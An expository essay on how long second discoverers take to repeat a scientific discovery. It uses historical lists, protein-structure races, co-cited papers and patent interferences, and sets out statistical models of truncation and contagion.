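The mean first-to-second gap is 9.7 years, more than three times the median, and 94 of the 128 gaps are shorter than the mean. A few very long gaps pull the mean above the median. The five longest, at 147, 107, 93, 80 and 55 years, make up 39 per cent of the combined length of all the gaps.

One of the entries without enough dates shows how much a single gap can change the mean. It pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin (1608) for the principle of hydrostatics, but Ogburn and Thomas gave no date for Archimedes. If they had, this gap of more than 1,800 years would have raised the mean from 9.7 years to about 24, while the median would have stayed at 3. The median is therefore a better estimate of how far apart discoverers usually are.

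The choice of which discoverers to compare has a similar effect. Measuring from the first discoverer to the last, instead of to the second, raises the mean gap from 9.7 to 13.1 years. The median doesn't change, because many entries have only two discoverers and many others list all of them in the same year.

Much of the difference between mean and median comes from mathematics. The 24 usable mathematical entries have a mean gap of 21.6 years and a median of 3.5, while the other 104 have a mean of 7.0 and a median of 2. Five of the six gaps longer than 50 years are in mathematics. This may be because a theorem stays the same for centuries, so a historian can recognise it in an old book, whereas an old machine or experiment is harder to match with a new one.

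The mean would be less misleading if, after each first discovery, a second discoverer had the same constant chance of success at any time and in any field. The median would then be the mean multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 6.7 years. About six of the 128 pairs would share a calendar year, and on average fewer than one gap would exceed 50 years. In the actual list, 48 pairs share a calendar year and six gaps exceed 50 years. These are far too many ties and too many very long gaps for a single constant rate, so the list probably mixes cases where several people were close to the answer at once with cases where hardly anyone was looking.

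This is also a reason not to quote the median alone. Only 11 of the 128 gaps are exactly three years long, so "about three years" describes few of the cases. The shares in the table better show how often a second discoverer arrived within a given time. The mean is appropriate only for estimating the total years that first discoverers saved across many discoveries, since the long gaps contribute most of those years, but anyone using it this way should say how much of the total comes from a handful of cases.

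### How the choice of cases changes the distribution

All of these figures describe only the cases that compilers noticed. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists are meant to show that several people are likely to have an idea at the same time once it is close to existing knowledge. Discoveries a month apart illustrate this better than discoveries thirty years apart. Ogburn and Thomas gave sunspots as an example because there were four discoveries "all in 1611", and they wrote in their note that most cases with widely different dates had "special explanations". Someone who thinks of a long gap as an exception has less reason to look for more of them, which makes the recorded gaps too short.

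The dates suggest that something like this happened. A gap shorter than a year appears in the list as one year if it crosses a New Year, but Ogburn and Thomas have 48 gaps of zero years and only ten of one year. Even if all ten were really under twelve months, the 58 gaps would have to average only about two months for so few to cross a New Year.

Some pairs were that close. Bell and Gray filed on the same day, and two men liquefied oxygen in the same month. But it is unlikely that most of the others were, especially since the entries for sunspots and the discovery of oxygen both turn out to involve different calendar years. It seems more likely that compilers, or the historians they relied on, tended to notice pairs that shared a year, and sometimes gave two discoverers the same year when the real dates were further apart. The 38 per cent share of same-year gaps is therefore probably too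 high.

Quarrels over priority also bring cases to a compiler's attention. They are easiest to start when both discoverers are alive and the order is unclear, so they favour cases with short gaps, although a colleague or fellow countryman may take up a dead scientist's claim. Quarrels can also supply evidence of the gap's length. Merton quotes a letter in which the surgeon William Halsted, whose biographer called him indifferent to priority, claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia "by about six years (or five)". Such a letter gives a compiler an estimate of the gap, but its writer has an interest in making the gap long.

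Priority disputes can also lengthen the recorded gaps. According to Merton, a standard reply to a claim of priority is to name someone even earlier. When J. L. Moreno and S. R. Slavson fought over who had originated group psychotherapy, Slavson answered that Moreno had not even invented psychodrama, which he credited to Karl Joergensen of Sweden. A compiler who accepts forerunners named to undercut a rival will often record a longer gap.

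The telescope shows how counting forerunners can lengthen the gap between discoverers. Ogburn and Thomas list three claimants in 1608, Hans Lippershey, Jacob Metius and Zacharias Janssen, who on their own would make it a same-year case. But they also list Giambattista della Porta in 1558, Leonard Digges in 1571 and Galileo in 1609, so the first-to-second gap is 13 years and the first-to-last gap is 51. They noted that these claims were still in dispute. Loose definitions of a discovery, as in this case, push the distribution towards long gaps, and so does weak evidence of independence. The longer the interval, the more time the earlier result had to reach the later discoverer through a book, a teacher or an unrecorded conversation.

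Multiples involving famous scientists are more likely to be recorded than those involving obscure ones. Galileo appears in seven of the 148 entries and Newton in five. Both were remarkable scientists, but historians have also studied them far more closely than most of their contemporaries. Merton and Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in priority, which was possible only because so many of his letters and papers were in print. A similar search of an obscure psychiatrist's papers might have turned up several multiples, but nobody had a reason to do one.

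Close study of a famous person's papers can reveal work done years before anyone else's. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again. Such cases add long gaps to the lists. Fame can also prevent long gaps, because people who might have made a famous discovery independently much later are more likely to hear of it first. A list published in 1922 also could not include second discoveries made after that year.

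In a 1978 study of the Merton and Ogburn–Thomas collections, Simonton concluded that the number of observed multiples may be far too low, particularly for those with few discoverers. His conclusion doesn't directly show how far apart in time the missing discoveries were. But a pair forty years apart seems easier to miss than a pair a week apart, because the two papers would be in different generations of journals and nobody who had read the first might still be around to recognise the second.

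These effects cannot be combined into a single correction. The preference for coincidences makes the same-year share too high, while loose definitions and doubtful independence exaggerate some of the longest gaps. The lists are perhaps most likely to omit dull cases, in which two little-known people published the same result three or eight years apart and neither complained. If so, mid-length gaps are underrepresented relative to short and long ones. The median could then be roughly right, but only if the errors on either side of it happened to cancel.

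Finding the dull cases requires a method that works even if nobody has remarked on them. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Garfield (2004) recalls that Merton's 1961 *New Scientist* article on multiples encouraged his interest in using the Science Citation Index to demonstrate unwitting replications. The index records which papers cite which, and later authors may cite two papers with the same result together even if the people who wrote them never met, quarrelled or became famous.

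## Gaps in modern databases of papers, proteins and patents

Unlike the historical lists, modern archives of papers, protein structures and patents have exact dates, and researchers can search them by a fixed rule. Some also include work that a team finished in secret before a rival's result came out, which is strong evidence that the team worked independently.

Once the first result is public, it is hard to be sure that a later team worked without it, so researchers who insist on independence have to exclude most later work. They then find only short gaps, whatever the true distribution is. If gaps were spread evenly from zero to twenty years, researchers who counted only those under one year would find an average of six months. An average gap from a database is hard to interpret without knowing the longest gap the method allows.

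### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at protein crystals. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, so whether they made the same discovery is less open to dispute than usual. Journals require authors to upload their structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive's records to find teams that had worked out the same protein's structure without seeing each other's results.

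The archive records the date when a team deposits a structure and the date when the public can first see it, called the release. The two are usually two to six months apart, and in between even the journal's referees cannot see the data. Release normally comes at about the time of publication, but the archive releases unpublished structures after one year. Hill and Stein's online appendix (2024) gives the steps for identifying a race:

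1. Group the proteins whose chains of amino acids are at least 50 per cent alike.
2. Treat the first structure to be public in each group as the winner.
3. Discard later structures that share an author with the winner.
4. Discard any structure that a team deposited after the winner's release.

Hill and Stein also dropped pairs with releases less than two weeks apart, because the order was unclear. This left 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. A losing team could still have heard a rumour about the winner, but the field is secretive, and most losers were taken by surprise near the end of their projects. Fifty per cent is a loose standard for "the same protein", but the estimated penalty for losing was much the same when Hill and Stein kept only proteins with identical chains.

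The University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University, for example, raced to find the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein.

| Stage | Irvine | Leiden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 | Leiden ahead by 224 days |
| Deposit | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 | Irvine ahead by 7 days |
| Release | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 | Irvine ahead by 63 days |

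The deposit date is the closest of these to the date of a working result, so the best estimate of the gap between the discoveries is a week. The other eight weeks of the release gap arose after both teams had finished.

Across the races, the loser's structure came out an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's. This delay probably reflects the speed of journals more than the speed of laboratories. The loser must have deposited before the winner's release, so the gap between releases is always shorter than the loser's wait between deposit and release. That wait is usually two to six months and should not exceed a year. The gap between deposits can't exceed a year either, and it is a better measure of how far apart the teams were. Deposit dates are public, so anyone can calculate that gap for all the races.

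Hill and Stein used release dates because they were studying credit. Losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning papers over five years. When Hill and Stein divided the races into three groups by the time between releases, papers that came out within about a month of the winner had no citation penalty, while those delayed by about eight months had a penalty of 50 per cent. The delay may not be the whole cause, since losing teams can decide whether to hurry, revise or give up, and the slowest teams may differ in other ways.

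They also studied 1,778 cases in which the losing team had collected its data but had not deposited a structure when the winner's came out. These teams released their structures an average of 2.13 years after the winner, about six times the delay in the main sample. But this is not a gap between independent discoveries, because the losers could use the winner's structure to help solve their own and often widened their projects to make up for having lost.

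### Papers that other authors cite together

When two teams deserve credit for the same discovery, later authors often cite both papers side by side in the same brackets. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for papers cited together in this way and found 10,927 pairs. Clancy explains that each paper needed at least five citations, and that at least three papers citing both had to be available in full so that the algorithm could check whether the two references appeared together.

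In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard describes four measures of how similar two papers are: how often authors cite them together, how similar their texts are, how many months apart they appeared, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users can choose how similar two papers must be to count as twins, so the typical gap depends on their choice. Anyone who selects pairs partly because they appeared close together will find short gaps. To study timing, it is better to select pairs by citations and text, then count the months between them.

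Back-to-back papers also need separate treatment. Their publication gap is zero because an editor chose to print them together, but the teams may have finished months apart. Hill and Stein excluded such pairs from their protein races, while Bikard treats back-to-back publication as a sign that two papers are twins, so the average gaps from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

Joint citation doesn't set a maximum gap, but the matching rules may include a date limit, and users should check for one before calculating an average. Even without a limit, long gaps are unlikely to appear in the data. If an eight-month delay can halve a paper's citations, later authors will seldom give equal credit to a paper published five years late. Clancy reports that the twins appeared close together in time, but the method would tend to produce that result even if long gaps were common. Hill and Stein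 add that the method misses pairs in which one paper took most of the citations or the second team abandoned its project. Bikard's search would have missed Mendel in the 1890s, when hardly anyone cited him.

### Patent interferences

Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had filed first. When two parties claimed the same invention, an examiner could declare an interference, a proceeding to decide who had priority. Cohen and Ishii (2005), in *Competition, innovation and racing for priority*, randomly sampled half of the interferences declared between 1988 and 1994 and obtained enough information on 668 of them.

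In the 584 cases analysed for timing, the average gap between the two sides' filing dates was 0.92 years, or about 11 months. The standard deviation was 1.13 years, and the gaps ranged from zero to 10.47 years. Given this mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, implies that at most 23 per cent of the gaps exceeded three years and at most 7 per cent exceeded five. The true shares are probably much lower. If the gaps followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, the median would be between seven and eight months, and about 4 per cent would exceed three years.

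The filing dates are those the patent office accepted as each side's starting point. Many come from an earlier foreign or American application that already described the invention, so they can be well before the filing of the patent in dispute, but they are still not dates of invention. The side with the later date won 32 per cent of the cases. If those outcomes were correct, the side that filed first had invented second about a third of the time. But around three-quarters of interferences settled before a final hearing, so many of the outcomes were not a judge's finding about who invented first. In about 8 per cent of cases, the office concluded that the two sides had separate inventions, so an interference alone does not prove that both sides invented the same thing.

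The gap also depends on when firms choose to file. An established firm may hold back an invention that would compete with its own products, then file earlier than it would have preferred because a rival has filed. Cohen and Ishii modelled such a firm's filing date as a compromise between its preferred date and its rival's filing date. In 49 cases where the second filer looked like an established firm, the average gap was 1.14 years. They estimated that, without the competition, these firms would have filed about two years later than they did, making the average gap more than three years. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases.

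The second party had to file within a year of the first party's patent being issued, so the longest possible gap between filing dates was the time the first application spent under examination plus one year. An old parent application could push the first filing date back further, which may explain how a gap of more than ten years got into the sample. American applications were secret until the patent was issued, so a rival who filed before then could not have read the first one at the patent office. A rival who filed in the year after the patent was issued could have read it, but needed stronger evidence of having invented first.

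### Papers that displace the same reference

Li and colleagues searched papers from 1900 to 2020 and stated no limit on the time between rivals, so their method could find gaps of up to 120 years. But it provides much weaker evidence that two papers contain the same discovery.

They measured displacement with a score called the D-index:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. If 350 papers cite only the new paper, 100 cite both and 550 cite only the references, the score is (350 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.25. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with scores above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as multiples.

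Their main evidence that such papers serve the same purpose is that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference were in the same field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random pairs. But this compares each paper with its reference, not with its supposed rival. The fields are also as broad as molecular biology, where two papers can report entirely different discoveries.

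Some of their own examples show why a shared reference is not enough. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, a founding work of chaos theory, displaces Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection currents. Another paper could displace Rayleigh's by explaining convection better, even if it had nothing to do with chaos. John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games displaces John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, which covered so many topics that several different discoveries could displace it.

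The method also does not establish that discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues present Alonzo Church (1936) and Alan Turing (1937) as rivals who each reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 work. Elsewhere in the study, they use Turing's paper as an example of one that displaced Church's. They also describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before finishing their model.

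Li and colleagues used a language model to help identify their 624 multiples. In their published prompts, they asked the model whether a paper's advance on its reference was in theory or in method, not whether two rival papers made the same discovery. It seems best to treat these multiples as candidates until someone has read and compared the papers.

The study's "waiting time" appears to run from the old reference to the paper that displaced it, which was 6 years from Gödel to Turing and 47 from Rayleigh to Lorenz. It doesn't measure how soon a second person would have replaced the older work.

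### How the limits affect the results

| Record | Average gap | Longest gap the method allows | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | About 4 months between releases | 1 year, but usually 2–6 months | Strong, because both teams deposited before either structure was public |
| Paper twins | Depends on which pairs the user selects | No limit from joint citation alone, but long gaps are unlikely | Moderate, because later authors credit both teams |
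| Patent interferences | About 11 months between filings | Examination time of the first application plus 1 year, or longer with a parent application | Moderate, and weaker if the second party filed after the first patent was issued |
| Papers displacing the same reference | None reported | 120 years | Weak, because one rival may have built on the other |

In the 1922 list, at least 70 of the 128 usable gaps between first and second discoverers were longer than one year, so a search with the protein archive's one-year limit would have missed more than half of them. A three-year limit, such as the one for a patent that spent two years under examination, would have missed at least 54.

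The modern averages of four and eleven months mostly describe pairs in which the second team had finished, or nearly finished, by the time the first team's result became public. Comparing them with the 1922 list's mean of 9.7 years therefore doesn't show that gaps have shrunk.

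## Correcting for researchers who stop when they hear the news

The protein archive has a one-year limit that its users can look up and allow for. The historical record has a similar limit, set by how long news of the first discovery takes to reach a rival. Gaps longer than this are lost, which is called truncation. This can hide most of the difference between a field where the next discoverer was a year away and one where the next was a decade away.

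### A model of one rival who stops

Suppose one team makes a discovery, and a single rival who knows nothing about it is still working on the same problem. The model needs two quantities:

- *h* is the rival's hazard rate, the chance per year that the rival solves the problem, given that it is still unsolved. The model keeps *h* constant, so the rival's mean wait is 1/*h* years. A hazard rate of 0.1 per year means an average wait of ten years.
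- *T* is the disclosure delay, the number of years before the rival hears of the first discovery and stops.

The chance that the rival is still working after *t* years without interruption is exp(−*ht*), where exp means a power of the constant *e*, about 2.718. A multiple enters the record only if the rival finishes before the news arrives, so

*p* = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

where *p* is the chance of a multiple.

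To find the mean recorded gap, *m*, imagine that nobody ever stopped. A share *p* of rivals would finish before *T*, with a mean gap of *m*. The others would still be working at *T*. Under a constant hazard rate past effort brings the answer no closer, so they would need another 1/*h* years on average. The two groups together must have a mean wait of 1/*h*:

1/*h* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(*T* + 1/*h*)

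Solving for *m* gives

*m* = 1/*h* − *T* / (exp(*hT*) − 1)

With a disclosure delay of two years, the results are as follows.

| Rival's true mean wait | Chance of a multiple | Mean recorded gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost 100% | 0.25 years |
| 1 year | 86% | 0.69 years |
| 3 years | 49% | 0.89 years |
| 10 years | 18% | 0.97 years |
| 30 years | 6% | 0.99 years |
| 100 years | 2% | 1.00 years |

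Raising the true wait from one year to ten lengthens the mean recorded gap by only about three months. However slow the rivals are, the mean can't exceed half the disclosure delay, *T*, because the gaps for the few slow rivals who finish before disclosure are spread almost evenly between zero and *T*.

Even that three-month difference is useful only to someone who knows *T* precisely. If the news took 1.4 years to arrive instead of two, rivals with a true mean wait of ten years would have a mean recorded gap of 0.68 years. Rivals with a one-year mean wait and a two-year delay would have almost the same gap, 0.69 years. The two delays differ by about seven months, and historians rarely know that precisely when somebody heard about a result.

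The share of discoveries that become multiples is much more informative. It falls from 86 to 18 per cent as the wait goes from one year to ten, and the first equation can be turned round to recover the hazard rate:

*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

To use this, a researcher needs a count of singletons as well as multiples. Ogburn and Thomas listed only multiples, so a researcher can't get *p* from their list.

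Their list also can't have a single disclosure delay of two years, since about a quarter of its gaps are longer than ten. Someone can independently make a discovery 34 years after the first person only if they haven't heard about it in all that time. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes Merton's multiples as ideas that somebody will propose again "if news does not travel fast enough". Long recorded gaps therefore come disproportionately from results that few people heard about, such as Mendel's, and a list's average gap partly measures how obscure its discoveries were. Merton quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who complained as early as 1828 that scientists without an official inventory of discoveries risked repeating one another's experiments every day.

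News can also arrive in pieces, before the first team has finished. *The physicists philosophy of physics* notes that half-formed ideas spread as gossip, through casual remarks that nobody recognises as important until they reach someone ready to act on them. This gossip may discourage one rival and give another the missing idea, in which case that rival's discovery is not independent.

### Whether rivals really do stop

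The model assumes that everyone who hears the news gives up at once. Since 2000 the US patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, instead of when it grants the patent. Lück and colleagues (2020), whose study Clancy summarises, compared applications from just before and just after the change. Because of the earlier disclosure, 5 to 15 per cent fewer later applications overlapped with pending ones.

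The model predicts a much larger fall. If the change had cut the disclosure delay from three years to 18 months, and rivals had a mean wait of ten years, the chance of a multiple would have fallen by nearly half, from 26 to 14 per cent. The three-year figure is only illustrative, but almost any large cut in *T* gives a similar result. The actual fall may have been smaller because most inventors don't read other people's applications, or because many of the overlapping applications came from people who had read them and hoped to patent a variation. Either way, the publication of a result is a poor guide to when a rival stops.

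Protein researchers also often continue after the news is out. Besides the 1,611 races between teams that had both finished, Hill and Stein studied 1,778 cases in which the loser completed a structure after the winner's was public. A historian counting only independent discoveries would leave out these cases, even though all the losers kept working.

Truncation therefore has two causes, which affect a forecast differently. Some researchers stop when they hear the news and never produce a second result. Others continue with the help of what they heard and produce one, often sooner than they would have unaided, but it doesn't count as a multiple because it wasn't independent.

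### The dispute over contagion

In the 1980s, sociologists argued about the effect of news using counts of how many people made each discovery, not the dates. Simonton had reported in 1978 that a Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the counts collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. A Poisson distribution describes how often something happens when one occurrence doesn't change the chance of another. If each possible discovery had one discoverer on average, 37 per cent would have none, 37 per cent one and 26 per cent two or more. Simonton used the word "nulltons" for the first group, the discoveries that somebody could have made but nobody did.

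Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that scientists talk to each other. They published two papers in 1983, *Historical distributions of multiple discoveries and theories of scientific change* and *Multiple discoveries in science: A test of the communication theory*. According to Simonton, they argued that a "negative contagious Poisson model" fitted the counts better. Rutherford, in *On a Contagious Distribution*, used "contagious" as a statistical term for a process in which the chance of success depends on the number of earlier successes. Under negative contagion, each success makes another less likely, as would happen if rivals heard the news and gave up.

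The two models predict different variances. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Negative contagion lowers the variance below the mean because it prevents large clusters of discoverers from forming, while positive contagion raises it above the mean.

Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagious model and the simple one gave virtually the same predictions because the mean and variance were so nearly equal. His own collection, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's all showed a small positive contagion effect, which should have been negative if news had been stopping people. He also ran six computer simulations, adding features such as problems of unequal difficulty and the communication of successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of discoverers per multiple, but they differed in the number of nulltons, which nobody can count.

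Simonton's estimates are a fair objection to the negative contagion model, but they are weak evidence that rivals kept working after hearing of a discovery, because the truncation model also produces counts that look like a Poisson distribution. Suppose there are so many rivals that one success hardly changes their combined hazard rate, *h*, and that all of them stop after *T* years. The number of extra discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *hT*. If *hT* is two-thirds, for every 100 discoveries with two discoverers there will be about 33 with three and 7 with four. An ordinary Poisson distribution with a mean of one and no stopping gives 100, 33 and 8. A list of a few hundred cases is too short to distinguish the two.

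The counts also depend only on the product of *h* and *T*. They would be the same for a mean wait of three years with a two-year delay as for a mean wait of 30 years with a 20-year delay, because *hT* is two-thirds in both cases. The dispute could therefore have been settled without anyone learning how long the second discoverer would have taken.

A small positive estimate might also come from two larger effects that cancel. Some problems attract far more people than others, and pooling them raises the variance above the mean even if no discovery affects any other. Statisticians call this apparent contagion, and Long notes in *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process* that it can produce the same distribution as true contagion. Stopping would lower the variance, so the net effect could easily be close to zero.

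More recent evidence supports the idea that problems are very unequal. Li and colleagues found a long tail of large clusters in their own multiples and in three other collections: Merton's 264 cases, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and a Simonton collection that they put at 1,434, far more than the 579 he analysed in 1979. This finding and Simonton's good Poisson fit to Merton's data could both be right. Most multiples have only two or three discoverers, so a Poisson distribution can account for nearly all the variation while failing on the few largest clusters.

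The two sides were closer on timing than the dispute suggests. In another 1986 paper, Simonton wrote that a contagious model adds a restriction on communication that "induces approximate simultaneity". This is the truncation effect. Researchers stop when they hear that someone else has made the discovery, so the late discoveries never happen and the ones that remain look nearly simultaneous.

### Inferring the wait from how often researchers are scooped

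One way to avoid the truncation problem is to ignore the recorded gaps and measure how often a rival makes the discovery first. Clancy starts from Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent of whom said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when they answer, the risk of being anticipated over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. The figure is similar in the protein archive, where 2.9 per cent of proteins had independent discoverers.

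Clancy then imagines a researcher who abandons an idea that would have taken a year to publish, and assumes that the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year. If this yearly chance is *r*, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is (1 − *r*)²⁰.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no rediscovery in 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 years |
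| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |

If the risk of rediscovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, an idea is more likely than not to go two decades without being rediscovered. Clancy thinks even this may overstate how replaceable a typical discovery is. If the project takes two years instead of one, the annual risk halves, and the chance of no rediscovery in two decades rises to 74 to 82 per cent. For important discoveries, he suggests a risk of 10 per cent a year is plausible, which lowers that chance to 12 per cent.

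These results depend heavily on the length of time to which the scooping rate applies, and for proteins a year is too long. The archive's window for a second discoverer is usually two to six months. If 2.9 per cent of proteins have a second discoverer within four months, the hazard rate is about 0.09 per year, the mean wait for rediscovery is about 11 years, and the chance of no rediscovery in 20 years is 17 per cent, rather than 54 to 67. That chance would be 3 per cent if the period were two months and 31 per cent if it were six. The protein data therefore suggest that discoveries are considerably more replaceable than Clancy's calculation implies, at least if proteins that are only 50 per cent alike count as the same discovery.

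Patent data have the same problem. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives an interference rate of 0.02 per cent. But interferences covered only rivals who filed within a limited period, so this rate is a poor measure of how often someone else would eventually have invented the same thing.

Clancy also looks at patent rejections, which cover a longer period. Between 2008 and 2017, examiners cited about 14 per cent of the patents in a large sample from 1999 to 2007 when rejecting later applications for lack of novelty. He estimates that at most 57 per cent of those rejections ended the application, which leaves about 8 per cent of patents reinvented in a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on this figure because it leaves out inventors who searched the patents first and gave up, and includes some who copied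 a patent and got caught.

Hagstrom's survey sampled researchers, not problems, so a problem with five teams had five times as many chances to appear as a problem with one. The survey rate is therefore probably too high for a randomly chosen problem, though it may be about right for the problem a randomly chosen researcher is working on.

### Cases in which news could not travel

The other remedy is to look for discoverers whom the news could not reach. No disclosure could make them stop early, so the gap is not truncated and shows how long the second discoverer took.

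| Discovery | First | Second | Gap | What kept the news from the second discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinants | Seki, 1683 | Leibniz, 1693 | 10 years | Japan's isolation from Europe |
| NP-completeness | Cook, 1971 | Levin, 1973 | 2 years | The Cold War |
| A working public-key cipher | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Official secrecy |

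Determinants are numbers that show whether a set of linear equations has exactly one solution. Seki Takakazu described them in a Japanese manuscript of 1683, and Gottfried Leibniz described them in a letter to the French mathematician L'Hôpital in 1693. The gap is usually given as ten years, but Leibniz's unpublished papers show that he was working on determinants by 1684 and perhaps earlier, so the two men could have been a year apart, or Leibniz could have been first.

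Seki and Jacob Bernoulli also both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. The numbers appeared in posthumous books by Seki in 1712 and Bernoulli in 1713. Whitty cites Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier, who judge the discoveries independent, and more striking than the case of determinants because the numbers are so specific. We can infer little from the one-year gap about when either man found the numbers, since both had been dead for years. Whitty adds that a quarrel within the Bernoulli family arguably kept Jacob's book from appearing before Seki's.

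A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and a fast way of solving it would give a fast way of solving every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved in 1971 that a basic problem in logic has this property. Leonid Levin published a roughly equivalent result in Moscow in 1973. According to Wikipedia's *List of independent discoveries*, Levin didn't know of Cook's work because of Cold War barriers, and few people in the West knew of Levin's until about 1978. Levin's journal had received his paper in June 1972, only 13 months after Cook's conference paper of May 1971.

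Someone else in Canada or the United States could easily have found the theorem too. Whitty thinks that Jack Edmonds, 70 miles away in Waterloo, or Cook's former colleague Richard Karp could have done so. Both soon heard of Cook's result, so nobody can say how long they would have taken. We have a date for Levin's discovery because he was in Moscow and had not heard the news.

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that it was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and in January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like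 Williamson's in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described essentially Cocks's method in April 1977.

The gap is nearly seven years for the idea, two years and ten months for key agreement, and three years and five months for the cipher. These gaps run from internal British reports to public American ones, so they include some time that the Americans spent writing up their results. The three cases are also not separate, because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were working on a problem that Diffie and Hellman had posed, much as Cocks was working on Ellis's.

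The three gaps in the table average 5.1 years. If they came from an exponential distribution, which a constant hazard rate implies, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean would run from about 2 to 25 years. The way these cases were chosen also makes the average too low, because a discovery on one side of a barrier counts as a multiple only if someone on the other side eventually made it too. Clancy gives an example of a longer wait that no list would include. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

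Isolation may bias the gaps the other way by changing what people work on. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. In a study Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found from paper titles that scientists on the two sides drifted further apart in subject each year until the war ended. A rival cut off from the rest of the field may take longer to reach a particular result than one cut off only from that result. This is less of a worry for public-key cryptography, because the British could read the open literature and only their own results were secret.

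A barrier between disciplines can keep researchers from hearing about a discovery almost as well as one between countries. *Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical models that researchers in different fields found again. George Udny Yule's 1925 model of growth reappeared in work by Enrico Fermi in 1949, and Herbert Simon's 1955 model in a 1992 paper. For the five models with usable dates, the first rediscovery came 16 to 37 years after the original. These examples were chosen to show that rediscovery happens, so we can't use them to estimate the typical gap, but they show that a result can be in print for decades without reaching the people who need it.

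A better test would start with one side's discoveries and search for their counterparts on the other. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and counting how many had a Western equivalent. The papers without one would be as informative as the rest, since each would show that the West needed longer than the period of isolation to make the same discovery.

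### How much depends on the assumptions

All the estimates above assume a constant hazard rate. Clancy points out that the chance of rediscovery could rise as surrounding knowledge fills in, or fall as the field moves on to other things. Suppose that the rival's hazard rate starts at zero when the first team succeeds and then rises steadily, and that the mean wait is still ten years. With a disclosure delay of two years, only 3 per cent of discoveries would become multiples, compared with 18 per cent under a constant rate. Anyone who assumed a constant rate would calculate from that 3 per cent a mean wait of 64 years instead of ten. A falling rate would make the estimate too short. The rate falls when many rivals are close to finishing at the time of the first discovery and the rest have barely begun.

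Problems also differ in popularity. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and that papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Suppose that nine in ten ideas face a 1 per cent yearly risk of rediscovery and the remaining, popular ideas face a 16 per cent risk, for an average of 2.5 per cent. If every idea faced the average risk, 60 per cent would not have been rediscovered after 20 years. With the unequal risks, the figure is 74 per cent overall but only 3 per cent for the popular ideas.

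The popular ideas would also dominate any list of multiples, making up 16 of every 25 in a one-year window despite being a tenth of all ideas. A waiting time calculated from famous multiples is therefore a reasonable starting point for problems many people already recognise as important, but far too short for the rest.

The last assumption, that a rival existed at all, is the hardest to check. Merton observed that the record seldom shows who else was trying to solve a problem, so we don't know how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. In the terms used here, nobody knows the hazard rate or how it depends on the number of people trying.

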